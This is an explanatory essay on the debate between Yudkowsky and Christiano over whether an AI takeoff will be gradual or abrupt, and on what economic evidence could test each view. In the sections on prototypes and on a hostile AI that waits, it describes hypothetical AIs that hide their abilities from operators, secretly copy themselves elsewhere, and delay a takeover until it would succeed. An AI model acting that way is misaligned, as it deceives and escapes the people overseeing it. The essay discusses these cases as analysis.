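# Testing forecasts of a sudden AI takeoff: why normal economic data could not refute them, and what evidence could

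## The two forecasts and how they were stated

An AI "takeoff" is the transition from AI with small effects on the world to AI with overwhelming effects. People who expect one disagree about what the world will look like just before its last stage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, is the best-known defender of what can be called the sharp-break forecast, that the economy will look normal until AI causes a late, abrupt change. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), is the best-known defender of the gradual forecast. He expects AI to have very large and growing economic effects for years before its most extreme ones.

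The dispute grew out of an online debate in late 2008 between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. They argued about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they called "foom". Hanson thought the change would spread over decades, as the Industrial Revolution did.

Much planning depends on which forecast is right, as Scott Alexander (2022) explained in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If the change is gradual, everyone will see it coming. Researchers can learn by testing AI systems somewhat weaker than humans, and governments have time to get involved, though the outcome will then depend on the usual messy political and economic competition. If the change is abrupt, there is little warning, and researchers must work out in advance, without trial and error,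 how to make the first very powerful AI safe.

### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in "Takeoff Speeds", an essay he posted in February 2018. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would still be enormously useful. So by the time incredibly powerful AI arrives, AI that is "merely very powerful" should already have transformed much of the economy. He guessed that this weaker AI might push growth to about 50 percent a year, and that it would arrive years before the stronger kind. He thought the history of technology mostly supported him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

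To make the claim checkable, he tied it to world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Under his criterion, the doubling test, takeoff is gradual if a complete four-year period in which world output doubles comes before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He also expected a doubling in eight years to come before any doubling in two.

The word "complete" means that the four years have to end before the fast year starts. A looser wording would make the gradual forecast come true automatically, because any year in which output doubles will normally fall within a four-year period in which output at least doubles.

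The growth rates follow from compound interest. If output doubles in *n* years at a steady yearly rate *g*, then (1 + *g*)ⁿ = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/*n*) − 1.

| Time for output to double | Growth per year | Output after four years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present pace) | about 3% | 1.1 |
| 8 years | about 9% | 1.4 |
| 4 years | about 19% | 2 |
| 2 years | about 41% | 4 |
| 1 year | 100% | 16 |

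This is a demanding standard for the gradual side. Suppose AI raises world growth to 10 percent, about three times the normal pace, and holds it there for four years. Output rises by 46 percent. If output then doubles in one year, Christiano loses by the terms of his own test, even though people would have noticed something extraordinary during those four years. A result against him would therefore show only that growth had not averaged 19 percent over four years before the one-year doubling, not that the economy had looked normal until then.

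The historical record mostly supports Christiano's forecast, though it may be weak evidence. The research group AI Impacts looked for past cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Output estimates for those millennia are little more than population estimates, so both exceptions are uncertain. Even if both are real, a one-year doubling after 3 percent annual growth would be a much sharper break than either.

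### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in a chat on September 14, 2021, and then argued with Christiano directly. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the log that November. It contains the clearest early statement of the sharp-break forecast, though in much of it Yudkowsky complains that Christiano's essay misdescribed the view it opposed.

In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano wrote that on the rival view, growth goes from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30. Growth of 3,000 percent would multiply output 31-fold in a year, and people would presumably still be alive to measure it. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, growth stays at about 5 percent (Christiano corrected this to 3 or 4) "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", so that "there's never a point with 3000%/year". He expected world output "to stay on trend up until the world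 ends abruptly". His reasons were that regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from transforming the economy, and that the AI that ends the world would cross a threshold its predecessors had not.

This makes the doubling test awkward to apply. If everyone dies during an ordinary year, no statistical office will ever report a one-year doubling, so the test, taken literally, is never resolved. Yudkowsky was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, as long as an AI "consuming and transforming the solar system" within days could count as the one-year doubling. He called that conclusion "massively overdetermined". Under this rule the two men give opposite answers to the same question, although nobody would survive to check the result if Yudkowsky were right.

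Christiano restated his view in terms of what AI can do, with output as a consequence. In each field, he expected AI systems to become steadily more useful until they contributed as much as the people working in it. He thought AI's impact would then take about a year to double, compared with weeks or less in a foom. He applied the same reasoning to the most dangerous system anyone could build. If a prototype could foom in a day, an earlier one, built years before, could have foomed in a month, and so would have foomed first.

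Toward the end of the night they looked for something both could observe while still alive. Christiano suggested 10 percent growth in world output in a single year "before doom", which he thought very likely, though it might come too late to help much. Yudkowsky thought it "genuinely hard" to reach. He wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic year, and he said 10 percent growth was compatible with his model. But he granted that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would sound "much more like Paul's Prophecy is coming true". They postponed setting the terms of a bet.

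Neither man was certain. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Alexander.

### Why a "slow" takeoff need not come later

Christiano called his own view "slow takeoff", a name that has caused confusion ever since because the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already used "slow" to describe how long a takeoff lasts. In Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as AI Impacts summarizes it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. If world output doubled in four years, and soon afterwards in one, the takeoff would be moderate on Bostrom's scale but slow by Christiano's definition.

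Christiano used "slow" to mean that AI would affect the economy more before the extreme stage, not that the extreme stage would come later. A "slow" takeoff could finish thirteen years before a "fast" one begins. In a gradual world, for example, output might double between 2027 and 2031 and then again within 2032. In a sharp-break world, output might grow 3 percent a year until a sudden takeoff ends that world one afternoon in 2045.

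Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, admitted to having long misunderstood "slow takeoff" as a claim about calendar time. Raemon weakly expected gradual takeoffs to be faster than sharp ones, because people use AI to help build more AI throughout a gradual takeoff, whereas in a sharp one nobody applies it seriously to AI development until near the end. Raemon recommended the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and worried that policymakers who heard "slow" would conclude that they had plenty of time.

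Yudkowsky disliked the framing for a different reason. Christiano had written that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky pointed out that people who held the slow view in 2021 usually expected the big effects to come later, counting from 2021. The effects came "earlier" only relative to the moment when superintelligence becomes reachable, which has no fixed date because it depends on how one thinks machine intelligence grows. This seems right as a criticism of the slogan, but it doesn't affect the doubling test, which concerns only the order of two events.

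### Three questions people run together

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed to some extent about three separate questions: when powerful AI will arrive, how abruptly it will arrive, and whether it will kill everyone. This is part of why their exchange is hard to follow.

The date and the abruptness of takeoff are separate questions, but an earlier date leaves less time for a four-year doubling of the world economy to happen first. Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether his prediction would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano answered that he would have been wrong, provided that the phrase meant something like a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors built around a star) and not just that "things feel crazy". A person can therefore expect a sharp break, as the test defines it, without a theory about thresholds or sudden insights, just by believing that superhuman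 AI is very close and that the world economy cannot change enough in the time left.

Whether everyone dies is easier to separate from how sudden the takeoff is. At one point in the chat, Yudkowsky made up a story in which his opponent wins. Somebody uses fairly crude language models to persuade voters in a few rich countries to open their borders and permit housing construction. World output doubles over four years, and only then does anyone build the AI that ends the world. Yudkowsky concluded, "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." Alexander noted that a sharp takeoff could also end well, since a single developer might control the whole process and, if it were careful enough, get everything right.

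Economic data are therefore mainly evidence about how abrupt a takeoff would be. Four years of AI-driven growth at 19 percent a year would refute the sharp-break forecast but barely affect Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting extinction. Similarly, a decade of ordinary growth would not make AI any safer.

### Falsification and the likelihood ratio

In the chat, Christiano was mainly frustrated that he could not find out what the sharp-break forecast ruled out. He told Yudkowsky that it predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand". Philosophers of science have two standard ways to state this kind of complaint, one strict and one a matter of degree.

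The strict one is falsification. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) held that a theory is scientific only if it can be falsified. In the simple version that the encyclopedia entry *Falsifiability* gives, a hypothesis is falsifiable if it logically implies a prediction that someone could check. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis is false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. A hypothesis whose prediction holds may still fail another test.

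Most evidence is less decisive than that. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence by dividing the probability of an observation under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. *Likelihood ratio*, an explainer by So8res, takes its example from a murder-mystery board game in which Mr. Boddy has been stabbed and the suspects are Professor Plum and Mrs. White. If Plum were the killer, there is a 25 percent chance he would have used a knife; if White were, the chance is 5 percent. The ratio is 25/5, or 5 in favor of Plum. A detective who first thought the two equally likely to be guilty should now think Plum five times as likely as White. A detective who first thought White ten times as likely as Plum should now think her only twice as likely. The knife doesn't falsify either hypothesis, since either suspect could have used it. Proof that Plum spent the night in another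 city would falsify the hypothesis that he did the stabbing, however suspicious he had looked before.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* gives the general rule that an observation supports one hypothesis over another exactly when it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. A theory can therefore lose support relative to a rival without ever being refuted, if observations keep occurring that are more probable under the rival.

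The rule also applies when an observation favors neither forecast. Suppose the gradual and sharp-break forecasts both assigned a 95 percent probability to ordinary growth of around 3 percent in a given year, long before the dramatic change predicted by either. If growth that year is ordinary, the ratio is 95/95, or 1, so the result is no reason to become more or less confident in either forecast.

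## Why the sharp-break forecast expects no early economic effect

Christiano argues for a gradual takeoff on the assumption that slightly worse technology gives slightly worse AI, and that slightly worse AI changes the world only slightly less. Yudkowsky thinks either assumption can fail. An AI with 95 percent of the final design may be much less than 95 percent as capable, and an AI almost as capable as the final one may still add almost nothing to world output.

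Yudkowsky's reasons are scattered through the seven-hour log that he and Christiano published. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander sorts the main ones into two groups, and someone could accept either without the other. In the first, regulation or AI systems that hide their abilities could keep smooth technical progress from showing up in economic statistics. In the second, thresholds and self-improvement would make the technical progress itself abrupt.

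### Regulation and slow adoption

Yudkowsky's main example was vaccines. Scientists can already design one in a day, he said, but getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that does the design in an hour saves only 23 hours. He thought much of the economy works this way. Airplanes and medical technology are expensive mainly because of regulation, and building houses is more or less illegal. Flawless machine translation wouldn't let people work and trade freely across borders, because language is only one of the barriers. Governments could already open their borders and permit more housing if they badly wanted to double output, but they don't.

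In Yudkowsky's view, the economy rewards cleverness only when there is enough of it to get around the rules. A 10 percent better version of e-gold, an earlier digital currency, would have been pointless because e-gold was already illegal. Bitcoin got past the regulators and grew to be worth a trillion dollars. An AI able to destroy the world would also get past them, because it would not seek their approval. Yudkowsky also thought that world output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance, and that only something as drastic as an AI building its own molecular machinery could move it off that trend permanently.

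Christiano answered that people could build many more factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and all the components of data centers. Some governments might refuse to allow it, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky replied that every developed country rejects open borders, and that regulators everywhere make the same mistakes "with an almost perfect precision". Christiano also expected adoption to speed up gradually, because current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast, so AI in between should take an intermediate time.

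Christiano seems right that a worldwide prohibition is unlikely. Open borders is also an odd comparison, since voters have reasons to oppose immigration that don't apply to solar panels. But Yudkowsky's argument only requires delays longer than the gap between useful AI and lethal AI, not a prohibition. If that gap is two years, a three-year approval process is enough. His example was a company with the technology to make a car drive itself properly, in a world that would end a few years before regulators approved the car. (Christiano thought self-driving cars would be common by then, so the question would be whether companies could improve the ones already on the road.) Approval can speed up in an emergency, as it did for the first Covid-19 vaccines. Even then, regulators authorized the vaccines about eleven months after scientists designed them, and the design had taken only a tiny fraction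 of that time.

This reason has observable consequences. World output should stay near its trend, and in regulated industries the gap between what AI can do and what anyone may use it for should widen. It also led Yudkowsky to predict that AI investment would grow rapidly mainly if AI could make huge profits in some way that bureaucracy couldn't block. When Christiano described trillions of dollars flowing into AI research, with AI revenue probably in the trillions as well, Yudkowsky called it "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The later record of AI investment is a partial test of his prediction.

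### A threshold of generality

Even without regulators, Yudkowsky would expect weaker AI to matter much less than Christiano does, because he thinks general intelligence has a threshold. His evidence is that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of what he called human "brain tech" but far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the world.

The argument is about what kinds of minds are possible. Evolution selected early humans for chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brain could also build nuclear plants. Because natural selection adds a few genes at a time, some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must open up a huge range of new abilities at once, and AI researchers might find a change like it. Alexander adds that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but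 only the second led to mathematics and nuclear weapons.

Yudkowsky's other analogy is the nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor. In a pile, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before, so *n* generations multiply the number of neutrons by *k*ⁿ. If two almost identical piles each start with a million neutrons, then after 10,000 generations a pile with *k* = 0.999 has about 45 left, while one with *k* = 1.001 has about 22 billion.

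He applied this to AI that improves itself. The process dies out if each improvement leads on average to slightly less than one further improvement of the same size, and runs away if it leads to slightly more than one. Christiano had written that AI which is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky accepted the order but asked how long the interval would be. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is an instant on an evolutionary timescale. For AI he guessed a month, or possibly an hour.

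Machines may also think much faster than people. Alexander quotes a calculation from Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that a mind running a million times as fast as a human's would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It would cover the time from Socrates's birth to Alan Turing's death in about 21 hours. Yudkowsky argued that historical growth rates describe what human minds achieve at human speed, so we have no reason to expect those rates to hold once the minds change.

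Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by saying that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, which for them depend very little on science or technology, rather than for usefulness. So a simple change that would have made them much better at technology could go unused for millions of years. AI companies want useful systems and would look for such a change from the start. Alexander compared evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive finally notices, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but few companies would take that long to notice. Christiano similarly argued that if generality is so valuable, designers will give up speed or accept higher costs to get it early, and the first general systems will be weak.

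Yudkowsky found that last point "very plausibly true". He also granted that modern training methods produce systems that are broad and shallow, which is somewhat closer to the path Christiano describes. But he didn't think this meant a weak general system would stay weak for long. He argued that once it existed, somebody would run it with a hundred times the computing power, and that Christiano had given no reason why the next stage should take five years.

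Magnus Vinding (2020) raises a different objection to the analogy in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. He argues that the gap between chimpanzees and humans is in an important sense a step from zero to one, which nobody can repeat. Humans already have symbolic language, for example, so a smarter being could not be the first to acquire it. This is a good reason to doubt that superhuman AI would stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. It answers Yudkowsky's argument about growth less well, because an AI that starts below the threshold could still cross it and go from minor effects to very large ones.

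The chimpanzee case is a single example, and neither man can show which features of it carry over to AI. Alexander ended up thinking it deserved little weight. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticizes Christiano's answer, but the essay's argument moved its author only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

Yudkowsky did not think a threshold would give much warning. When Christiano asked whether graphs of AI performance against model size would look distinctive near "the real core of generality", Yudkowsky suggested that the decisive system might show no big jump on the tasks people were already measuring, and instead do unexpectedly well on less popular ones. The nuclear pile gives more warning than that. Below the threshold, each neutron added to the pile produces a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, counting itself, before the chain dies out. That is 10 at *k* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99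 and 1,000 at 0.999. A neutron counter would therefore show the threshold approaching, but the pile would not yet generate useful power. If AI self-improvement works in a similar way, any warning would appear in the speed of AI research, and world output would show very little.

### Prototypes ahead of products

Yudkowsky expects the decisive AI to be a research prototype, more advanced than anything on sale. Turning a prototype into a product takes time, so the best prototypes are ahead of the best products. The developers may well see obvious commercial uses for their breakthrough, but he expects things to go wrong before they can sell it.

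Yudkowsky sketched one way this could happen. A company uses an AI internally on a dozen experiments, where it helps a little with building smaller AIs. The company then applies the next version to itself, gets a substantially better system, and gives it ten times as much computing power. The result is general enough to realize that it should hide from its operators, and it secretly builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. By then, no customer has paid for any of these systems. Yudkowsky warned readers not to treat the story as his whole view, and offered it as a counterexample to the claim that an AI with nearly all of the final technology must already have had a large effect.

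He took more counterexamples from ordinary business. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95 percent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. No earlier company with nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. An AI project can likewise have 19 of the 20 insights it needs and hardly work until somebody supplies the last one.

Christiano agreed that individual projects often suddenly start working, but he didn't expect the best systems in the world to do so, because their developers have already made the easy improvements. He wanted to see prototypes in other fields that had gone straight from doing nothing to having a large impact, as precedents for an AI prototype going from doing nothing to taking over the world. Yudkowsky asked whether AlphaFold 2 counted. This system, from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes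 of proteins far better than researchers in the field had expected. Christiano didn't know what it was good for and guessed its value was fairly small.

Christiano also argued from profit. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train an AI that would merely transform it, and would have made "absurd profits" in those six months. Yudkowsky objected that this assumes half the money buys roughly half the ability and that the builders can control the result. He thought any AI able to transform the world quickly, despite bureaucratic resistance, would already be dangerous enough to run away if its builders had not aligned it properly, so sensible builders would hold it back. He agreed that an earlier version of the technology might earn a lot as a translator for six months,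 but that wouldn't double world output.

If Yudkowsky is right about prototypes, laboratories should have systems well ahead of the ones they sell. People inside the laboratories can check this, but outsiders have to rely on what the companies disclose. AI revenue is poor evidence of such a gap because it comes from the products already on sale.

### Research paths that few investors have noticed

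The decisive prototype might also come from a line of research that hardly anyone is funding. Yudkowsky's examples were the Wright brothers' airplane, which cost very little compared with total spending on transport, and the first nuclear reactor and bomb, which cost very little compared with all military research. His example from AI was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Many companies were investing billions in better software, but no other medium-sized team with a large company's computing power was trying to build that particular program.

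Yudkowsky borrowed the idea of a "secret" from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses the word for something that people could find out but few know. By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano's forecast requires that there be no large secret on the way to powerful AI, so that nobody can spend a billion dollars on the crucial approach before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it. Yudkowsky thought a civilization like that would have had vaccine factories ready when Covid-19 appeared. He allowed that the crucial approach might lie in the middle of the investment boom, but said he would still expect abrupt and fatal behavior from AI.

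Christiano replied that heavy investment would make it much harder for anyone to jump ahead suddenly. In 2021 he estimated that about $10 billion a year went to AI research and about $100 billion a year to computer hardware research, and he expected the total to reach trillions. He thought AlphaGo had gained so much because a large laboratory took an interest in a problem that individual programmers had worked on until then, which happens only once. In an industry that had already spent trillions, many people would be looking for any cheap and valuable improvement. He also doubted that an approach could be crucial for general problem-solving yet no help with everything else people do with AI. He said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if AI research spending jumped from $100 billion over its entire history to $1 trillion in a single year.

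Whether Christiano's rule about crowded fields applies depends on how one draws a field's boundaries. In 1903, powered flight was an uncrowded part of the crowded field of transport. After any surprise, someone can say that the successful approach was a small field of its own, so the rule never applied to it. To make the rule testable, Christiano would have to name the field in advance. The rule would then predict that abrupt gains in that field are rare and get rarer as spending rises, and people could count them. The gradual forecast could still be right if there were several medium-sized secrets, as long as no single one took AI from modest usefulness to overwhelming power.

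Yudkowsky said that even if a trillion dollars went into what looks like AI research, as Christiano predicts, the decisive system could still turn out to be "a weird prototype off to one side of that".

### A hostile AI that waits

An AI with hostile aims has a reason to do nothing until it can win. Yudkowsky compared an AI that can hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators with one that can hide all of it. The first waits because it would get caught. The second may be only slightly more capable, but it attacks, so a small rise in ability produces a complete change in behavior.

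Suppose the AI's takeover attempt has a 50 percent chance of succeeding today and would have a 99 percent chance in a year, and that its operators will shut it down if it fails. Waiting is better unless the AI has about a 50 percent chance or more of losing its opportunity during that year, for instance because the company replaces it with a newer model. Fast progress makes waiting more attractive because the AI's chances improve quickly, but it also makes early replacement more likely.

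In Alexander's example, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it believes it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that can destroy humanity. It waits a year and hides how capable it is, so the economy grows less that year than the AI's real abilities would have allowed, and then the world ends. People can also have reasons to hide an AI's abilities. Yudkowsky thought that a laboratory would keep quiet about an AI good enough to alarm outsiders but not good enough to save the world.

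Christiano didn't discuss concealment separately in the chat, but his general view implies that earlier AIs would be worse at hiding and that their operators would catch some of them. Yudkowsky had already described such an AI, which only partly understands its situation and avoids some of the things its operators would object to. In his main scenario, the operators are delighted that it has learned to behave. Yudkowsky is predicting what people will see, but they would see the same thing if the training had worked.

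The idea that an AI is waiting explains the lack of early attacks much better than it would explain a lack of revenue. An AI that wants to stay in operation has good reason to be useful to its owners, and useful AI earns money. It can hide its ability to design weapons and still write excellent software.

### Christiano's general reply

Christiano's general answer was that a slower foom would come before a fast one. He started from the point where AI doubles the combined productivity of people and AI at improving AI. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the times keep halving, their total never exceeds twelve months. So his gradual takeoff also ends very fast, and *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that it is much faster than in any mainstream view.

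He disagreed with Yudkowsky about when AI would overtake people. He expected this to happen when AI became about as fast at research as people are, and asked why it would happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds instead of a year. He compared that view to predicting that human culture would overtake biological evolution only once culture was infinitely fast, when he thought the obvious prediction was that it would do so once the two were equally fast. Yudkowsky asked in reply when exactly in prehistory they had been equally fast, and doubted that anyone could measure that or the overall speed of AI progress.

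The nuclear pile helps show when Christiano's argument works. A runaway pile can grow slowly. At *k* = 1.0001 the number of neutrons takes about 69,000 generations to grow a thousandfold, compared with about 234 at 1.03. A team that raises *k* in tiny steps will reach the slow version first, but a team whose smallest step is 0.05 may go straight from 0.98 to 1.03 and skip it. So Christiano's argument works only if progress comes in small steps, which is why he relied so much on the claim that heavily funded fields leave few large gains to find. People must also use the slower systems when they become available, so it matters to him that regulation will not restrict them in every country.

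He allowed for one exception. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it could do, and then one day became willing. So a long enough delay in adoption could produce a sharp break even if Christiano is right about the technology.

### How regulation removes the economic tests

Most of these disagreements should lead to different predictions about AI revenue. Christiano said that if a prototype can end the world out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear just as suddenly. The same should be true if sudden jumps come from crossing a threshold of generality or from a neglected line of research. People could then look for sudden large revenues and count how often they occur.

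Yudkowsky's point about regulation rules out this test, because even if the technology jumped, the product would still have to wait for approval and the fortune would not appear. Christiano said the main thing he had learned from the conversation was that Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to come out of nowhere with an AI that earned a lot of money, even if they could do so with an AI that ended the world. He said this "cuts out a lot of the easily-specified empirical divergences", because money had been the only general way to tell whether an advance was a big deal.

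The remaining room for an early economic effect is mostly in lightly regulated industries. Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in revenue, he would choose something like Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, or AI companions. But he cautioned that competing companies might earn much less than their products were worth to customers, so a large technical advance could leave revenue almost unchanged. Christiano noted that programmers take time to adopt new tools, which would smooth out revenue even if the technology improved in jumps. Steady growth would not have counted much against Yudkowsky's forecast either, because he could imagine a much better Codex within ten years, and AI companions as a hundred-billion-dollar industry, before any general AI appeared.

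Slow adoption also gives no particular reason to expect a sudden catastrophe. Someone who thinks regulators will hold AI back for decades while the technology improves smoothly would agree with Yudkowsky that output will stay on trend during the delay, but would expect no catastrophe afterward. If world output stays on trend while AI improves, that is evidence of slow adoption, but it doesn't show whether there is a threshold, a secret or a hostile machine waiting to act.

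## Why world output responds late even when AI improves smoothly

Slow adoption is one reason world output might stay on trend while AI improves. Another is that AI begins as a tiny part of a very large economy, so its output can grow at a steady, rapid rate for years before it noticeably changes the total. This would be true even if every company adopted each new AI system on the day it appeared. If AI's output grows tenfold every year, it can go from about a thousandth of world output to more than half in three years.

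### Adding AI output to human output

The forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that Christiano could lose by his own doubling test even if AI develops gradually, because AI might have no major effect on the economy until it is about to transform it. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI substitutes perfectly for human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one to three times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to the level of human output, which nearly doubles the total. Growth in human output completes that doubling, so Christiano narrowly wins.

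For other growth rates, suppose human output grows 3 percent a year and AI output grows by a factor of *g* each year. Let human output be 1 and AI output be *a* at the start of the first year in which total output doubles. Doubling requires 1.03 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), so *a* = 0.97/(*g* − 2). Working backward from these values gives world growth in each of the four years before the doubling year.

| AI output multiplies each year by | Fourth year before | Third year before | Second year before | Last year before | Total output over the four years | Doubling test |
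|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 10.8% | 20.6% | 39.4% | 68.3% | ×3.13 | gradual |
| 3 | 5.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 52.2% | ×2.19 | gradual |
| 4 | 3.6% | 5.4% | 12.3% | 36.0% | ×1.67 | sharp |
| 10 | 3.0% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 14.1% | ×1.26 | sharp |

The dividing line is at a *g* of about 3.2. (If *g* is 2 or less, total output never doubles within a year, because even AI output doesn't grow that fast.)

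In the bottom row, AI output grows tenfold every year, including the years when world output grows 3 percent. Someone who watched only world output would see two ordinary years, a good one, a boom and then a doubling, and might easily suppose that there had been a great discovery just before the boom. Tenfold growth is very fast, but it is smooth, and anyone tracking AI output separately would have seen it all along.

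### Ten billion dollars in a hundred-trillion-dollar economy

AI revenue of $10 billion a year is a lot for a new industry, but it is less than 0.01 percent of a world economy of more than $100 trillion. Nobody measures the world economy that precisely. Even in the United States, which has some of the best statistics, full-year 2025 growth was revised down by 0.1 percentage points, Quartz reported. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, that routine correction is worth about $30 billion.

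Revisions to quarterly figures are larger. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) first estimated growth in the first quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 2.0 percent, then revised it to 1.6 percent and later to 2.1 percent. Forecasts are even less precise. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* projected world growth of 3.1 percent for 2026, and three months later its *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) projected 3.3 percent. The difference is more than $200 billion of output, or twenty times the AI revenue in this example.

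In the additive model, the amount of warning depends on how fast AI output grows. Suppose AI output reaches $10 billion in a world where people produce $100 trillion. If AI output then triples every year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins about eight and a half years later. If it grows tenfold every year, the doubling begins after about three. World output looks the same in both cases at first. AI first adds a full percentage point to world growth in the fifth year at the slower rate and in the third year at the faster one. Growth statistics would therefore give a few years' warning at the slower rate but almost none at the faster one, because the doubling would probably have begun before anyone published the third year's figures.

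Revenue is only a rough stand-in for AI's contribution to output. But even if the true contribution were ten times revenue, it would still be under 0.1 percent of world output.

### Christiano's revised odds

When Christiano wrote "Takeoff Speeds", he gave himself a 30 percent chance of losing the doubling test. In his comments on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he raised this to 40–50 percent. He thought the economic output of general AI was already growing faster than threefold a year, which in the simple model would mean losing. But he put almost all of that probability on cases close to the boundary. His probability that AI would skip the intermediate stages altogether, as Yudkowsky expected, had kept falling, to below 10 percent, depending on how one defines such a case.

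Christiano listed several reasons why the real takeoff should be slower than the model suggests. People and AI will probably be worth more together than separately, at least for a time. An AI that can do an hour's work but not a month's project needs people to plan and connect the pieces. He gave perhaps a 30 percent chance that this limit alone would produce a clearly slow takeoff. Factories and computers will also take time to build, and twice as many researchers don't make discoveries twice as fast. And some of AI's recent growth came from rapidly rising investment, which is hard to sustain once the sums are huge.

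Other factors could make takeoff faster. Only a small minority of people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems might. If half of AI output went back into AI research, progress would start to speed up when AI could do the work of millions of people, long before it could do the work of billions. In the table, *g* would rise while AI was still only about a thousandth of the world's workforce.

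Two papers examine what could prevent that. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI research slows down if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly. Making AI cheaper to run matters as much as making it more capable, because cheaper AI allows more automated researchers, and a fixed number of them cannot sustain exponential growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds computing power and data as possible bottlenecks. AI laboratories spend much of their computing power on experiments, so better ideas may not help much if the laboratories lack the computing power to test them.

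Christiano thought the biggest question was probably how much revenue general AI would earn before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, he thought he would very likely win the doubling test. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AI. Some reasonable measures of output would then probably show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, mainly because they would value AI research differently. He joked that the most charitable reading of his forecast would use the valuations of alien accountants looking at Earth, and he thought a fast takeoff was fairly unlikely by that measure.

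### Tasks that hold back the rest

The additive model assumes that AI can do everything people do. Until it can, people and AI will do different parts of the same work, and the parts that AI can't do, which economists call "weak links", will limit the value of the rest.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it had for a century before. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks whether anyone who was told in 1970 how cheap computing would become would have predicted such steady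 growth.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper on the US economy, gives a formal version of this argument. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

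Software is about 2 percent of the US economy. If σ is 0.5, infinitely good software raises output by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider automating cognitive work, which they treat as half of all labor. That half accounts for about a third of the economy. At their preferred σ of 0.3, automating it raises output by about 19 percent (18 in the paper). If σ is 0.75, output more than triples, and if σ is 1, output becomes infinite.

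The result therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured for AI. The calculation also assumes that the office workers whose tasks disappear do no other useful work. If they did, output would rise further. I would not take 19 percent as a forecast, but the example shows how AI could become superhuman at a large part of human work without output exploding.

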